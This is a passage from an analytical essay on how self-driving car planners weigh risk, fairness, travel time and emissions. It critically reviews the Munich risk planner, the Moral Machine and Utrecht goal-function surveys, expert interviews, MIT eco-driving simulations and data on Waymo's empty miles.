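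Geisslinger kept the 247 of 273 participants who spent at least two seconds on every question. On average, they gave 53.5% of the weight to total risk, 34.7% to the worst off and 11.7% to equality. For 80.6% of them, some set of weights fitted all nine answers, compared with about 7% for random answers. This is decent evidence that the three principles capture how people answer such questions.

The study is weaker evidence for the average weights. Geisslinger recruited participants through LinkedIn and the journal article, and most were German men in their twenties. They also disagreed widely: the weights they gave the worst off ranged over about 85 percentage points. Still, replacing equal weights with these averages gives equality less than half the weight of total risk, so the score no longer improves when only the safest person's risk rises. But in the overtaking example, the car now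 passes close to the cyclist.

The survey did not cover travel time. Geisslinger, an engineer, set the weights for speed, lane position and overall risk by trial and error in a baseline planner, and kept them fixed. The participants therefore influenced how the car divides risk among people but not how much risk it accepts for a faster trip.

### Results in simulation

Geisslinger and colleagues ran their planner on 2,000 CommonRoad scenarios, some recorded on real roads and others designed to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimised only the risk to the car's occupants, and a standard planner, which ignored risk. The simulated road users followed fixed paths and didn't react to the car, so the team left out the responsibility term.

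The team compared the 100 highest risks for each group. It put pedestrians and cyclists in a single group, so the results don't show whether one did better than the other.

- For the car's occupants, the ethical and selfish planners produced similar risks.
- For everyone outside the car, risks were clearly lower with the ethical planner, above all for pedestrians and cyclists.
- The standard planner produced the highest risks for all groups.

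The simulated collisions support this less clearly. Total harm to people outside the car was similar with the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the small number of accidents and to errors in the risk model. Both are plausible, but the second matters because the planner relies on that model for every decision. Even with the ethical planner, pedestrians and cyclists had higher risks than the car's occupants, so the planner reduced the gap that concerned the expert group but did not close it.

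Geisslinger also tested each principle alone. Minimising total risk led to the least harm overall. The equality principle led to considerably less harm for pedestrians and cyclists but more for the car's occupants. Protecting the worst off produced the highest risks for pedestrians, some above 0.3, although it sounds like the principle that should help them most. A likely reason is that it ignores probability.

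### A version that learns to drive

Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, reused the Munich formulas for harm, total risk, equality and the worst off in reinforcement learning. Their system earns rewards for progress and speed but must keep its expected risk score below a limit. They trained it on 1,300 recorded scenes from Waymo's public dataset and tested it on 75 others. The table shows average risks on the study's own scale. The standard version was trained without the risk score.

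| Version | Risk to the car | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.082 | 0.398 |
| Selfish, strictest limit | 0.041 | 0.099 |
| Ethical, strictest limit | 0.029 | 0.071 |
| Selfish, loosest limit | 0.025 | 0.119 |
| Ethical, loosest limit | 0.031 | 0.099 |

Most of the improvement for others came from including any penalty for risk, even a selfish one, because a car that avoids crashes to protect itself also avoids hitting other people. The further gain from the ethical version was much smaller than the variation between scenes. Li and Okhrin conclude that protecting others also protects the car, but this did not hold at the loosest limit. In a simpler version without a memory of earlier moments, the ethical setting put others at more risk than the selfish one at all three limits.

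In one test scene, a cyclist was on a two-lane road with dense oncoming traffic. The ethical version stayed behind the cyclist, while the standard one tried to overtake with very little room. However, the system predicted the movements of pedestrians and cyclists by adding some noise to their recorded future movements, which no car on a real road would have.

The reward function also ranks outcomes. It deducts 15 points for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, the same as for leaving the road, and 10 for hitting a vehicle. Only the separate limit on risk distinguishes hitting a pedestrian from leaving the road.

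### The rider with the helmet

Goodall's example of the two motorcyclists is a good test of whether fairness terms solve the problem with minimising harm. Suppose a car must hit one of them, and the harm would be 0.4 to the rider with a helmet and 0.6 to the one without. Hitting the rider with the helmet results in the lowest total risk, the smaller difference in risk and the smaller worst harm, so it is the best choice under all three principles. These principles compare outcomes and don't account for what anyone did to stay safe.

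Goodall draws two possible lessons. One is that the car should ignore helmets. The Munich planner already does, because its harm curve only distinguishes people inside vehicles from people outside them. Two riders with the same mass and speed would therefore have equal risks. But if the car effectively chose between them at random, the average harm would rise from 0.4 to 0.5.

Goodall's other lesson is that maximising safety is too simple a goal. The responsibility term might help, since riding without a helmet is illegal in many places. But at the survey's weights, the planner would spare the helmeted rider only if the other rider's responsibility value exceeded about 0.91. It would have to disregard nearly all of the unhelmeted rider's share of the total risk because of a missing helmet, which seems even less fair than the original result.

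A defender of minimising harm could reply that a helmet still makes its wearer safer overall, because such forced choices are extremely rare. That answers the worry that riders would stop wearing helmets, but it doesn't make the choice fair to the rider who gets hit. A better reply is that most people already accept steering danger towards the better protected, as when a car risks a dented door to avoid a pedestrian. But the people in the car brought the heavy machine that creates the danger, and they did so for their own trip. The helmeted rider is no more dangerous than the other rider and took more care. Being better protected therefore seems a fair reason to bear more risk only for people who are also responsible for the danger.

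The same problem affects far more people in ordinary traffic. Goodall describes a patent in which a self-driving car between a large truck and a small car moves away from the truck and towards the small car. A crash with the small car would do less harm overall, but over millions of miles drivers of small cars would have slightly more crashes and truck drivers slightly fewer. He also warns that a self-driving car might stay farther behind vehicles that do more damage in a crash. More of its crashes would then involve small, cheap cars, whose owners often have low incomes. Income would appear nowhere in the code, so somebody would have to look for the pattern in crash statistics.

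### Who gains the time and who carries the risk

Driving past the vans at 50 km/h instead of 30 km/h saves the passenger 24 seconds and raises the risk of death by 26 in a billion. Goodall adopts questions about risk from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who distinguishes the people exposed to a risk, those who benefit from it and those who decide on it. Hansson asks whether the people exposed also benefit, whether they had a say, and whether the decision-maker benefits from risks to others. Here the manufacturer decides, the passenger benefits, and a pedestrian who steps out bears most of the risk and gains nothing from the faster trip.

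The Munich formulas compare risks but don't account for who benefits. If the passenger and the pedestrian have the same risk, the equality term is zero, even though only the passenger arrives sooner. The responsibility term partly corrects for this, because Geisslinger and colleagues give motorised road users a small responsibility value based on their mass, however well they drive. The planner therefore gives slightly less weight to the risk of its own occupants, which makes it more likely to protect others by exposing the occupants to more risk.

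One defence of the faster speed is that its risks and benefits even out for people who are regularly both pedestrians and passengers. They don't even out for a child who walks to school along a road that other people use as a short cut, or for anyone who can't afford the rides. Pedestrians may benefit indirectly, for example from cheaper deliveries, but a manufacturer that relies on this should have to show it.

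Forbidding any added risk to people who don't benefit would again make the car drive very slowly. It is more practical to require the car to accept some risk itself when this protects others. Tolksdorf and colleagues tested the drawbacks of this requirement. They criticise the Munich planner for estimating risk only from the car's own point of view. A driver with a self-driving car in her blind spot can predict its movements far less well than it can predict hers, so a lane change that the car calculates to be safe can be dangerous or frightening for her. They also claim that the planner ignores differences in how badly a crash hurts each side, but this is wrong because the planner's harm formula depends on mass and protection.

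Tolksdorf and colleagues simulated 683 scenarios at T-junctions, merges and on a motorway. An egoistic planner minimised risk assessed from the car's perspective, an altruistic one minimised risk assessed from other road users' perspectives, and a collective one minimised the average of the two. All three also optimised for progress along the route. Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective one raised the car's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. The altruistic planner had the worst overall results, because it put the car at considerable risk without consistently making others much safer.

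The collective planner hardly slowed the car. In all three types of scenario, the average distance it covered stayed within 2% of the egoistic planner's, and was sometimes longer. The car merged more assertively when other drivers could easily predict its movements and held back when they couldn't. The researchers set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, and those drivers never reacted to the car, so the percentages may be different on real roads. But if the pattern is similar there, passengers could take on a fairer share of the risk with almost no increase in travel time.

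## Public surveys from the Moral Machine to the Dutch goal function

Geisslinger's survey for the Munich planner reached 273 people, most of them young German men. The largest survey of the wider public is the Moral Machine, a website that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) opened in 2016. It asked visitors whom a self-driving car should kill when its brakes fail.

### Forty million answers about crashes

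Each session of the Moral Machine showed 13 crashes. The car could stay on course or swerve, and pictures showed who would die in each case. The victims differed in number, species, age, sex, fitness and social status. Some were passengers and others were pedestrians, some of them crossing illegally. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. People most strongly preferred to save humans rather than pets, more lives rather than fewer, and the young rather than the old.

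The countries fell into three broad groups, which the researchers called Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for the young was weaker in the Eastern group, which included Japan and Indonesia. People in poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more lenient towards pedestrians who crossed illegally. Awad and colleagues didn't think governments had to follow any of these preferences, but they warned politicians to expect a backlash if cars gave children no special protection.

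The survey has several weaknesses as a guide for programming cars. Every outcome in it is certain, whereas a planner works with probabilities. The philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids had already made this objection to trolley-style cases in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars* (2016). Someone who would save two pedestrians rather than one passenger hasn't said how much risk to the passenger is acceptable to remove a small risk to the pedestrians. The survey also asks about traits such as social status, which a car can't reliably detect and which German law forbids it to weigh. The sample was also self-selected, mostly college-educated men in their twenties and thirties, and collecting more answers from the same kind of people doesn't correct for that.

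The most damaging objection is that the questions left out the option of treating both sides equally. When *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Bigman and Gray, 2020) added that option, most people chose it over a preference based on age, sex or status.

A forced choice can make a preference that few people hold look like a majority view. Suppose 90% of people think age should not matter and 10% want to save the young. If the 90% must choose and do so at random, half of them pick the young person, so 45% + 10% = 55% of all answers favour the young. With millions of answers, that majority would be highly statistically significant.

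### Approving of a car without wanting to buy it

People may also want different rules for other people's cars than for their own. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016) surveyed Americans online for *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*. In one survey, 76% of participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. But participants preferred to buy a car that protected its passengers, and they said they would be only about a third as likely to buy a self-driving car if the government required it to sacrifice its passengers.

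Bonnefon and colleagues concluded that such a requirement could increase deaths overall. If self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, a rule that saves a few pedestrians in rare emergencies could lead to more deaths by putting buyers off. This depends on whether people would behave as they predicted, and asking them about being sacrificed probably makes a very rare event seem likelier than it is. The problem is also smaller for robotaxis, because passengers don't buy the car and may never think about its settings.

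People can therefore answer differently when asked which car they would buy than when asked which rule is right. Anyone who turns survey answers into software has to decide whether to use participants' preferences as customers or their views as citizens.

### Ethical goal functions

In *Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment*, the Dutch researchers Aliman and Kester (2019) favor letting citizens decide through ethical goal functions. These are formulas that score how desirable an event is, and society or its representatives write them with scientific help. The scores are cardinal, meaning that the size of the difference between two scores matters, not just their order.

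Classical utilitarianism scores only the result of an action, U(s′), where s′ is the state of the world afterwards. Aliman and Kester instead score the whole event as a particular person x sees it:

score that x gives the event = v(m)

The event consists of the situation beforehand, the action and the situation afterwards. The person's mental state, m, depends on the event, bodily feelings, past experience and what the person perceives. The function v, which can differ from person to person, turns that mental state into a number. If two crashes leave a pedestrian with the same broken leg, a function of the injury alone would give both the same score, but people may judge them differently if the car ran a red light in one.

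The argument for including all this is partly psychological. Aliman and Kester draw on the theory of dyadic morality, which holds that an act seems more immoral the more clearly people see an agent intentionally harming a vulnerable victim. A function that leaves out the agent, the act or the victim would then be a poor model of human judgement. *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* (2019) names the approach and presents it as a framework that prescribes no values itself but leaves society to supply them. Aliman and Kester admit that people can't score a film of every possible event, so any usable function must be approximate.

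Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics of automated vehicles*, applied the idea to driving. They started from a British consultation in which the Law Commission asked whether a self-driving car should ever exceed the speed limit or drive onto the pavement. The 178 respondents included carmakers, police forces, charities and private individuals, and they disagreed even about these two simple cases:

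- Some rejected speeding in all circumstances. Others would allow it for a few seconds, for example to finish overtaking before an oncoming car arrived.
- Most would let a car mount the pavement as a last resort to avoid a collision.
- A small majority would allow it at low speed to let an emergency vehicle pass.
- About a third would allow it simply to keep traffic moving.

The last answer is one of the few in this literature about travel time. A third of the respondents would let the car use pedestrians' space to prevent a traffic jam, while others said nobody should trade safety for convenience.

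Reed and colleagues argue that more detailed rules can't settle such questions, because nobody can list every situation in advance. Software that learns from examples of driving doesn't learn why a manoeuvre is right, so it can't apply that reason to a new case or provide a justification after a crash. In their view, a car needs a formula for good and bad behaviour, and in a democracy elected legislators should set it, because manufacturers will if legislators don't. Reed and colleagues also reject an "ethical knob" that would let passengers choose between protecting themselves and protecting others, because a selfish setting might kill a pedestrian who would otherwise have lived.

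They propose an international framework, perhaps under the United Nations forum on road traffic safety. Each country's transport ministry would then choose its own values after public consultation and tests in simulation. A car would switch functions when it crossed a border, much as drivers adjust to a new speed limit. Manufacturers could still make cars that drive differently, for example more comfortably or more sportily, as long as the cars stayed within the function.

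This division of labour leaves out the conflict between safety and time. Reed and colleagues describe a car that minimises the risk of harm while completing its trip within set parameters, including time. On the street with parked vans, a car allowed 90 seconds would choose option A, at 20 km/h. With 60 seconds it would choose B or D, and with 36 seconds it would have to choose C, at 50 km/h. Whoever sets the time limit therefore decides how much risk the car takes, even if parliament wrote the goal function.

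### The experiment in Utrecht

Four years later, *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions* (Gros, Kester and colleagues, 2025) estimated such a function from people's choices. Kester and a co-author, Marieke Martens, had also worked on the 2021 proposal.

The experiment described each possible outcome by six attributes: physical harm, psychological harm, the victim's responsibility for the danger, the victim's age, the legality of the car's action, and environmental harm. Each attribute had four levels. The first five came from earlier experiments, in which participants had rated them the most relevant. The researchers added environmental harm because participants had suggested it. Delay and damage to the car were also candidates, but the researchers did not test them.

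The team recruited 89 people with posters and announcements on a university campus and excluded two after attention checks. Each participant made 24 choices, drawn at random from a set of 30. Each choice offered two options described in words and a third in which the car took no action. For example, one option might be a severe injury to a child who ran into the road while the car was driving legally, and another the death of a 60-year-old on a crossing after the car had run a red light.

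In the 12 "critical" choices, both A and B led to severe injury or death, and in the 18 "non-critical" ones, both led to a minor injury or none. Gros and colleagues never paired serious harm with slight harm because they expected people to avoid the serious harm every time, whatever the other attributes were, and they could learn nothing about those attributes from such answers.

### How a discrete choice model turns answers into weights

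A discrete choice model assumes that people give each option a score and tend to choose the option with the highest one. In the Dutch study, an option's score is a sum of coefficients, one for the level of each attribute, plus a constant for each position on the screen. The probability that someone chooses A is

P(A) = e^U(A) / (e^U(A) + e^U(B) + e^U(N))

where U is the score and N is the option of no action. Software then adjusts the coefficients until the model gives the highest possible probability to the answers that people actually gave.

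For example, suppose A and B differ only in that B kills the victim and A severely injures them, and 76 of 100 people choose A. The natural logarithm of the odds, 76/24, is 1.15, so the coefficient for severe injury is 1.15 higher than the one for death. An even split would make the difference zero, and unanimous answers would push it towards infinity.

The table shows the coefficients for the critical choices. Levels without a number did not occur in them.

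| Attribute | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | None | Minor injury | Severe injury: 0.45 | Death: −0.70 |
| Psychological harm | None | Low distress | Moderate distress: −0.99 | Severe trauma: −1.54 |
| Victim's responsibility | Full: 0 | Partial: −1.40 | None: −1.89 | Pushed, or similar: −1.47 |
| Victim's age | 80 or over: 0 | 50 to 70: −0.33 | 20 to 49: −1.77 | Child: −1.30 |
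| Legality of the car's action | Fully legal: 0 | Minor infraction: −1.71 | Moderate infraction: −1.24 | Severe violation: −1.87 |
| Environmental harm | Minimal: 0 | Low: 0.49 | Moderate: −0.41 | High: −0.60 |

Only the differences within a row are meaningful. The positive number for severe injury means only that people prefer severe injuries to deaths. The gap between the two is 1.15, as in the example, so the model predicts that about 24% of people would choose the death even if nothing else differed. That is hard to believe, and suggests that the answers are very noisy or that participants often looked at the other attributes instead.

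Gros and colleagues combined the critical and non-critical models into one goal function with two steps:

1. If one option causes at most a minor injury and the other causes severe injury or death, choose the less harmful one.
2. Otherwise, choose the option with the higher score, using the critical or non-critical coefficients as appropriate.

The result is a strict ranking with a weighted sum underneath. The first step is based on what the team saw in a pilot study with ten people.

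### What the function would trade

In the non-critical choices, avoiding a minor injury counts about 1.7 times as much as avoiding high environmental harm, because a minor injury scores 1.12 below no injury and high environmental harm scores 0.66 below minimal harm. The study's example of a minor injury is a small fracture, and its examples of high environmental harm are major pollution and large-scale destruction of the surroundings. A car that followed the function would accept the pollution to prevent the fracture. In the critical choices, the step from severe injury to death counts about 1.9 times as much as the step from minimal to high environmental harm.

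This rate can't give a value for a gram of CO2, because the levels of environmental harm are verbal and "moderate" covers both significant emissions and toppled light poles. The four ways of driving past the parked vans emit between 55 and 70 grams of CO2. All four are surely "minimal", so the function would treat them as equally harmful to the environment. The experiment left out delay, so it also provides no rate between injuries and travel time.

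Some of the function's other trade-offs are alarming. Suppose the car can either drive legally and kill someone, or briefly enter a bus lane, which the study gives as an example of a minor infraction, and severely injure that person instead. At the published coefficients, the death scores −0.70 and the injury scores 0.45 − 1.71 = −1.26, so the function ranks the death as the better outcome. It also ranks killing an 80-year-old (−0.70) above severely injuring a 30-year-old (0.45 − 1.77 = −1.32). The first step doesn't prevent either result, because severe injury and death belong to the same group.

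The participants probably didn't want a car that kills people to stay out of bus lanes. All of them said afterwards that physical harm should always count, and only 13% said this of legality. More likely, the experiment couldn't measure the coefficients precisely. The 12 critical choices produced 12 divisions of opinion between A and B, which aren't enough to determine the model's 14 differences between levels (one each for physical and psychological harm, and three for each of the other four attributes). The rest of the information has to come from the few people who chose no action. The bus-lane coefficient alone has a standard error of 0.38, and the death scores better by only 0.56.

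Gros and colleagues noticed part of this problem. They found 13 pairs of estimates in the critical model, and 30 in the non-critical one, that were so closely correlated that the data could hardly separate them. They dropped or merged levels until each model had about 14 coefficients. They used these simpler models to test the predictions, but the published coefficients come from the fuller models.

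The function also lacks a way to handle small risks. To compare a one-in-a-billion chance of death with anything else, a planner needs a measure of how much worse death is than no harm. But "death" appears only in the critical model and "no harm" only in the non-critical one, and the two models have separate scales. The researchers suggest that a car could classify a situation as critical when the probability and severity of harm pass a threshold. Their example of a low-stakes case is a choice between a minor delay and higher fuel consumption, but the function has no coefficient for delay.

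### How well the model fits

McFadden's rho-squared measures how well a model fits the choices people made. It is 0 for a model that gives all three options the same probability and 1 for a perfect model. Gros and colleagues report 0.43 for the critical choices and 0.46 for the non-critical ones, and call the fit strong. But people chose no action only 3.4% of the time, so a model that gave it that probability and split the rest equally between A and B would reach about 0.25 without using any attributes.

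As a harder test, the team had the model predict answers it had not been fitted to. They split the answers into five parts, fitted the model to four and predicted the fifth, then repeated this for each part. The model correctly predicted the choice between A and B in 63.8% of cases on average (range 57.5% to 66.6%), compared with 50% for guessing.

Even this result may overstate how well the model predicts answers. Each part contained 417 or 418 answers, neither of which is a multiple of 24, so some people's answers must have ended up on both sides of the split. The 30 choices were also the same throughout. The test therefore measures how well the model predicts more answers to the same questions, and the model might do worse with new people or new situations.

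### A loop for revising the function

Supporters of goal functions don't expect to get them right the first time. Aliman and Kester compare regular updates to elections, which let a society change its mind. Gros and colleagues describe a "socio-technological feedback loop" with four parts. In the first, design, researchers turn public preferences into rules for the car. In the second, developers build and test the system. In the third, operation, the cars' behaviour in traffic provides evidence for the next revision. The fourth, governance, keeps the rules within the law.

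The researchers next plan to show people simulated decisions together with the reasons for them, such as which attributes counted most. If people keep rejecting decisions that depend on the victim's responsibility, for instance, the researchers could change the weight given to responsibility, let that weight depend on the victim's age, or add a new attribute. Reed and colleagues would also have legislators review the function when accidents show that cars behave in ways the public won't accept.

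The loop could well catch a blunder like the bus-lane result, because most people who saw that decision in a simulation would object at once. It would be much worse at correcting everyday risks. On the street with parked vans, option D adds 4 in a billion to option A's probability of death, which nobody can see by watching a car drive past. Participants would notice the slow ride, though, so their feedback could gradually make cars faster unless the organisers also showed them the expected deaths and injuries for a whole fleet.

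Accidents have the opposite bias, since one shocking death gets far more attention than many small delays. A fair revision would need both kinds of evidence, a rule for combining them, and somebody answerable for that rule. Reed and colleagues would make the responsible minister answerable, as with other road safety decisions.

### Is such a function democratic?

Gros and colleagues present their function as a proof of concept and say that it represents their sample rather than universal principles. The sample differs greatly from the Dutch electorate. Of the participants, 78% were students, 80% were between 18 and 24, and only 8% mainly travelled by car. None was older than 54, yet in the critical choices the function gives the least weight to victims aged 80 or over.

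A larger and more representative sample would fix that, but the way situations are presented would still influence people's answers. In *Towards Societally Aligned Decision-Making for Automated Vehicles*, Gros (2026) reports from experiments with text, images and 3D video that moral priorities shift across situations and that more immersive formats lead people to focus more on outcomes. A ministry that showed films might therefore get a different goal function from one that sent out questionnaires, and neither format is obviously neutral. Some Utrecht participants said they would have been more confident if they could have seen the situation, and others doubted that they would give the same answers again.

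Averaging is also difficult because the participants agreed little with one another. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.29, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. Krippendorff recommends at least 0.67 even for tentative conclusions. Gros and colleagues reply that people hold different moral values for legitimate reasons and that democracies deal with this all the time. This is a fair defence of the data, but it makes a single set of weights harder to justify. When asked which attributes a car should never consider, 23% named environmental harm, while 9% said a car should always consider it, yet the function gives environmental harm the same moderate weight in everyone's car.

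The car also turns a narrow majority into a fixed policy, because it always takes the option with the higher score. In the invented survey where 55% of forced answers favour the young, a car built on those answers would save the young person whenever nothing else differed. The 90% who thought age should not matter would have no influence on the result. The Dutch experiment let people choose no action, but no action also has victims, so choosing it isn't the same as refusing to weigh ages.

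Bigman and Gray's result may explain a contradiction that Gros and colleagues found in their data. Participants often called the use of age ethically problematic, but age still affected their choices. Gros and colleagues see a gap between principles and practice. It's at least as likely that participants who had to choose between two descriptions used whatever information the descriptions contained.

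As one remedy, the Dutch team suggests looking for groups of people with similar values and estimating a function for each, but someone would still have to decide which group's function the car uses. Choosing among them at random, in proportion to their support, would give minorities some influence but make cars less predictable to everyone around them. Deliberation in public workshops, which Britain has tried, would at least let people hear objections to their first answers before anyone records those answers as weights.

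Some preferences shouldn't enter the goal function however many people share them. Most drivers in a survey might favor less protection for cyclists, for example. Under German law, a car could not use the coefficients for age even if they came from a perfect sample. Legislators can exclude such attributes, but they can't simply delete those coefficients and keep the rest. In the non-critical model, the estimates for child victims and severe trauma have a correlation of 0.77, so re-estimating the model without age would probably change the weight on trauma too. Running the experiment again without mentioning age would be safer.

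Despite these problems, a public survey can still show legislators that a proposed rule would outrage most people, and give them a range for weights they would otherwise have to guess. But a survey of 87 people on a campus can't support the much stronger claim that it measures the will of society.

### Reasons instead of weights

For *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), Suryana, Calvert and colleagues interviewed 18 experts on self-driving cars, 12 from universities and six from industry. They asked the experts for the reasons behind ordinary manoeuvres rather than asking them to choose between victims.

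The experts first described what a car should consider when planning a manoeuvre. The researchers sorted the answers into 13 categories, including safety, traffic law, fairness, trip efficiency, comfort and local driving customs. Only one expert raised environmental responsibility, and recommended keeping traffic flowing smoothly to reduce both fuel consumption and danger. Another expert pointed out that a car required to avoid all risk might never move.

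The experts then watched a video. In it, a passenger has an important meeting and will arrive on time in 20 minutes if the car keeps its speed. A cyclist ahead is travelling half as fast, and the road has a solid double yellow line that the car may not cross. The opposite lane is empty for now, but no safe place to pass is visible. If the car stayed behind the cyclist for the rest of the trip, it would take 40 minutes to arrive.

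Many experts distinguished between what the car would do and what it should do. They expected it to stay behind the cyclist, mainly because it is programmed to follow traffic law and avoid risk. Several thought it should overtake anyway, and only one, a specialist in self-driving car law, explicitly said it should not. Those in favour of overtaking mentioned the passenger's comfort, the traffic building up behind, higher emissions and the stress for a cyclist with a car close behind. Some expected the passenger to lose patience and take the wheel, which would not work in a car without a driver.

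In the interviews, experts cited safety to support opposite actions. Some thought it meant not crossing into the other lane, while others thought it meant not causing a queue whose impatient drivers might overtake dangerously. A survey that asked how much safety matters compared with the law would have recorded these experts as agreeing, although they disagreed about what would happen on the road. That disagreement is partly factual, and crash data could help to settle it.

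Suryana and colleagues draw three guidelines from the interviews. Safety always comes first. When strictly obeying the law would prevent comfort, efficiency or another value, the car should do the practical thing, provided that safety is "fully maintained". Obeying the law remains the default, and exceptions need a justification and limits.

The 18 experts, whom the researchers found through their own contacts and referrals, have no better claim to represent society than 87 people on a campus. Their guidelines also don't specify how much added risk is acceptable, and a planner needs that number. Overtaking a cyclist adds some risk even when the other lane looks empty, so "fully maintained" must mean that the added risk is small enough to accept in order to save the passenger 20 minutes.

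## Eco-driving at traffic lights

One expert in the interviews about overtaking a cyclist recommended smooth traffic flow because it saves fuel and reduces danger. Traffic lights are a good place to test that idea. *Mitigating Metropolitan Carbon Emissions with Dynamic Eco-driving at Scale* (Jayawardana, Freydt and colleagues, 2024), by a team based at MIT, simulates cars that adjust their speed to cut emissions as they approach a junction. Transportation Research Part C later published the study, according to MIT's *Eco-driving measures could significantly reduce vehicle emissions*. The simulated cars are semi-autonomous, with software controlling their speed, but a fully self-driving car could do the same.

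### How a car avoids stopping

A petrol car that stops at a red light turns its motion into heat in the brakes, burns fuel while it waits, and burns more to get back up to speed. If the car has the light's schedule, it can slow down early and reach the light on green without stopping. Jayawardana and colleagues assume that the car receives this schedule by radio or over the internet from up to 750 m away.

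Suppose two cars are 300 m from a red light that will turn green in 30 seconds. One stays at 15 m/s (54 km/h), gets there in about 20 seconds and has to wait. The other slows to 10 m/s (36 km/h) and arrives just as the light changes. If both then accelerate at 2 m/s², the car that slowed down is more than 3 seconds ahead by the time both are back at 54 km/h. It has also used less fuel, and it would have needed less distance to stop for a pedestrian on the way.

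Real junctions also have queues, turning cars and drivers who don't know the schedule. The MIT team therefore set the problem as a weighted sum over all vehicles, including those with human drivers:

total cost = sum, over all vehicles, of (CO2 emitted + α × travel time)

The weight α sets how much CO2 counts as equal to one second of travel time. The formula does not include deaths or injuries, and safety enters only through constraints on following distance, speed and acceleration.

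### Training the controller

The controller was trained by reinforcement learning in a traffic simulator. Its reward rose with the car's speed and fell when the car emitted CO2 or came almost to a halt. The controller's inputs were the car's speed, the distance to the light, the time left before the light changed, and the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles. It set only the car's acceleration, while a standard program handled lane changes.

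No single controller suited every junction. The researchers sorted the situations into 28 groups by the share of eco-driving cars, the number of lanes and the number of signal phases, and trained two controllers for each group. One had a heavy penalty for stopping and the other a lighter one. For each simulated situation, the software tried the 14 controllers trained for that share of eco-driving cars and kept the one with the lowest emissions, provided that

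- at least as many cars got through the junction as with normal driving,
- the next junction had room for any extra cars, and
- cars at the previous junction waited no longer on average.

If no controller met these conditions, every car drove normally and the saving was zero. This selection somewhat favours eco-driving, because the software chose each controller based on its results in the same situation. A city would have to simulate its own junctions accurately to do the same.

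### Results in three cities

The team simulated nearly a million situations at 6,110 junctions, in different seasons, weather and traffic. The table shows the reduction in CO2 at junctions during peak hours, depending on how many cars eco-drive.

| City | Junctions | 10% of cars | 20% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 621 | 5.6% | 7.9% | 14.5% | 21.2% |
| Los Angeles | 4,276 | 4.6% | 6.1% | 10.4% | 15.0% |
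| San Francisco | 1,213 | 6.4% | 7.2% | 9.6% | 10.9% |

Atlanta probably gains most because its higher speed limits and longer approaches give cars more room to adjust their speed. A few eco-driving cars produce more than their share of the saving, because the drivers behind them also have to slow down and so avoid stopping. When 10% of cars eco-drive, Atlanta gets about a quarter of the full saving and San Francisco gets nearly 60%.

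About 70% of the saving comes from 20% of the junctions. But most of the best junctions at 10% adoption are not among the best at 100%, so a city that installs transmitters at the most promising ones today may later have them in the wrong places.

Jayawardana and colleagues also estimate that full adoption would cut total American CO2 emissions by 1.3% to 2.7%. That is almost certainly too high, because they count every mile driven on the country's arterial and collector roads, including rural ones, as driving at a junction with traffic lights.

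The software rejected any eco-driving controller that reduced the number of cars getting through a junction, so the results could not show a reduction. In some cases more cars got through. The count does not measure how long individual trips took, and some may have taken longer.

The safety check covered 100 randomly chosen junctions and used five indirect measures, such as how close two vehicles came to colliding and how hard the second one braked. It found eco-driving about as safe as normal driving. The simulation had no pedestrians or cyclists in the cars' way, because the researchers assumed that they all obeyed the rules, and every turn across oncoming traffic had a protected signal phase. The result is therefore reasonable evidence about conflicts between vehicles, but it doesn't show whether eco-driving is safe for pedestrians and cyclists, who are most at risk.

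### When the objectives agree and when they conflict

Even in the simple example, the car that slowed down enters the junction at 36 km/h the moment the light turns green. A slow pedestrian may still be on the crossing, or another driver may be running the red light. A car that starts from a standstill gives them a few more seconds. A planner that ranks safety above emissions would slow the car further until the junction was visibly clear, and would lose part of the saving.

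Other drivers are a second source of conflict. The simulated humans follow a formula that is fitted to real driving but does not account for impatience. A real driver behind a car doing 36 km/h on a 54 km/h road for no visible reason may tailgate or overtake it. Jayawardana and colleagues acknowledge that the car's behaviour may seem counterintuitive and provoke unforeseen reactions, and call for studies of human drivers.

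These reactions can also cancel the saving. In one earlier simulation that the MIT team cites, when few cars were eco-driving, other drivers changed lanes so much that fuel use rose. In another, eco-driving cars accelerated so gently in dense traffic that they delayed the cars behind them and raised emissions.

Away from traffic lights, whether slowing down reduces emissions depends on the road. According to studies that Jayawardana and colleagues review, petrol cars use the least fuel per kilometre at about 60 to 90 km/h, and electric cars use the least energy at about 40 to 60 km/h. Slowing down on a motorway therefore helps safety and the environment but adds travel time. On the street with parked vans, slowing from 30 to 20 km/h helps safety but adds travel time and emits 10 grams more CO2. An environmental objective therefore conflicts mainly with travel time on fast roads and with safety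 on slow ones, so a planner needs a ranking that covers all three.

### Empty trips and extra travel

Even an efficiently driven car can cause needless emissions if nobody is in it. Waymo's robotaxis already operate in all three simulated cities. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, including 158 million in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area and Atlanta.

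Abdelhalim's *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles* analyses Waymo's reports to the California Public Utilities Commission. From August 2023 to December 2025, the company's cars drove 86.3 million miles in California, only 53.6% of them with a passenger. On the rest, the cars were heading to a pick-up, repositioning or waiting for a request. The share with a passenger rose from 36% in the first month but has stayed at 55% to 57% since mid-2025. Empty miles per trip fell from 5.1 to 2.8.

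Abdelhalim also cites an estimate that ordinary ride-hailing cars drive over 40% of their miles empty, so robotaxis are hardly worse than Uber. But they compare badly with private cars, which rarely drive empty.

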